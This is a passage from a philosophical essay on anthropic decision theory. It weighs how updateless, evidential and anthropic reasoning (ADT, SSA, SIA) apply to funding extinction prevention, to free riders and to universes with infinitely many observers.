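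So refusing to update can lead to bad bets too. DiGiovanni reports a result by Oesterheld and Conitzer that followers of EDT who use the minimal reference class do as well as if they had chosen a policy in advance. As he understands it, the proof requires that the people in your exact situation are the same people who act as you do, and that you care about them as much as about yourself. The first requirement may not hold in the jackets example, where people in the same situation might act differently, and it fails in Conitzer's white and black rooms, where people in different situations act alike.

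These conditions are hard for real people to meet. Armstrong thinks that altruistic and selfish philosophers who face the same bet and all use anthropic decision theory (ADT) are still not linked, because they would decide differently even if they believed they were. His paper doesn't cover links that are likely but not certain, which are probably the most common kind between people or civilizations.

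Different priors can also break the link. Suppose that about half of the 999 civilizations in a late-filter universe start with a 1 percent probability of a late filter and the rest with one in a million. If a program costs 10, the first group will pay and the second won't. The first group can then count only about 500 linked civilizations, which lowers its limit from 91 to about 83 but doesn't change its decision. Priors would have to vary much more to make linking irrelevant here.

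Disagreement could do more harm when agents need to cooperate. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, agrees that updatelessness is what you need if you only want to maximize expected value by a given prior. But Soto thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get trapped by their priors and fail to coordinate. A prevention program that needs money from several groups could fail this way if each group had committed to a different idea of a fair share.

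Some people will not link their decisions with anyone's, and they can do better than those who do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Suppose that 90 percent of people link their decisions, the rest follow CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. With random partners, those who link their decisions cooperate and get 1.8 on average, while those who follow CDT defect and get 2.8. The cooperators are still right to cooperate, since they would get only 1 if they all defected.

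A prevention program would have similar free riders, because people who don't pay for it also benefit from humanity's survival. If a tenth of the population refused to contribute, everyone else would have to pay about 11 percent more. This would hardly affect a total utilitarian's decision, because the program is so cheap compared with its benefits.

Turchin is unsure whether knowing the Doomsday argument is part of the setup that linked agents share. The answer also affects who counts as reasoning alike. If it is part of the setup, you are linked only with other people who know the argument, and he estimates that only a few thousand people understand it at any one time. They could not fund a program that needs support from most of humanity.

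But an updateless total utilitarian who has never heard of the Doomsday argument also values the program at 299.7 units, and will pay for the same reason as one who has. Since the argument makes no difference to the calculation, the people whose decisions are linked don't have to be limited to those who know about it. Knowing about it matters for people who update on it, because they may then decide differently from everyone else.

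### Infinitely many observers

Armstrong points out that both SSA and SIA break down if there are infinitely many observers. SSA depends on the share of observers who are in your position, but dividing one infinite number by another doesn't give a definite answer. SIA can fail even when the number of observers is finite, if the *expected* number is infinite. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of 2 trillion observers, a 1/4 chance of 4 trillion, a 1/8 chance of 8 trillion, and so on. SIA multiplies each possible universe's probability by its number of observers, which gives them all the same weight. But infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1.

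Armstrong says that ADT works as usual with infinitely many observers if the agents' utilities are bounded or if they have a finite number of options. But a finite number of options doesn't seem to be enough for a total utilitarian, since total welfare is infinite whichever option they choose. Even in the example with finite universes, if every observer gained one unit from a linked decision, the expected gain would be infinite, so the total utilitarian's values have the same problem that SIA has with probabilities.

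Bounded utilities keep the expected values finite, but they may also remove the reason to prevent extinction. Suppose the value of a population of N people is N/(N + 200 trillion), which can approach 1 but never exceed it. If humanity is alone, the short history is worth about 0.001 and the long one 0.5, so preventing extinction matters a great deal. If infinitely many people live elsewhere, the value is already at its limit of 1, and human survival adds nothing. ADT then gives the definite answer that both policies are equally good.

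You can avoid this problem by valuing your own civilization's future separately, or by comparing policies by their average gain per civilization. Both are choices about what to value, and UDT doesn't supply them. Followers of SSA or SIA could try a similar repair, but DiGiovanni notes that they would need a way to measure infinite groups of observers that gives sensible ratios between them. Every approach therefore needs an extra rule before you can use it to judge whether prevention is worthwhile, so the possibility of an infinite universe isn't a strong reason to prefer UDT.
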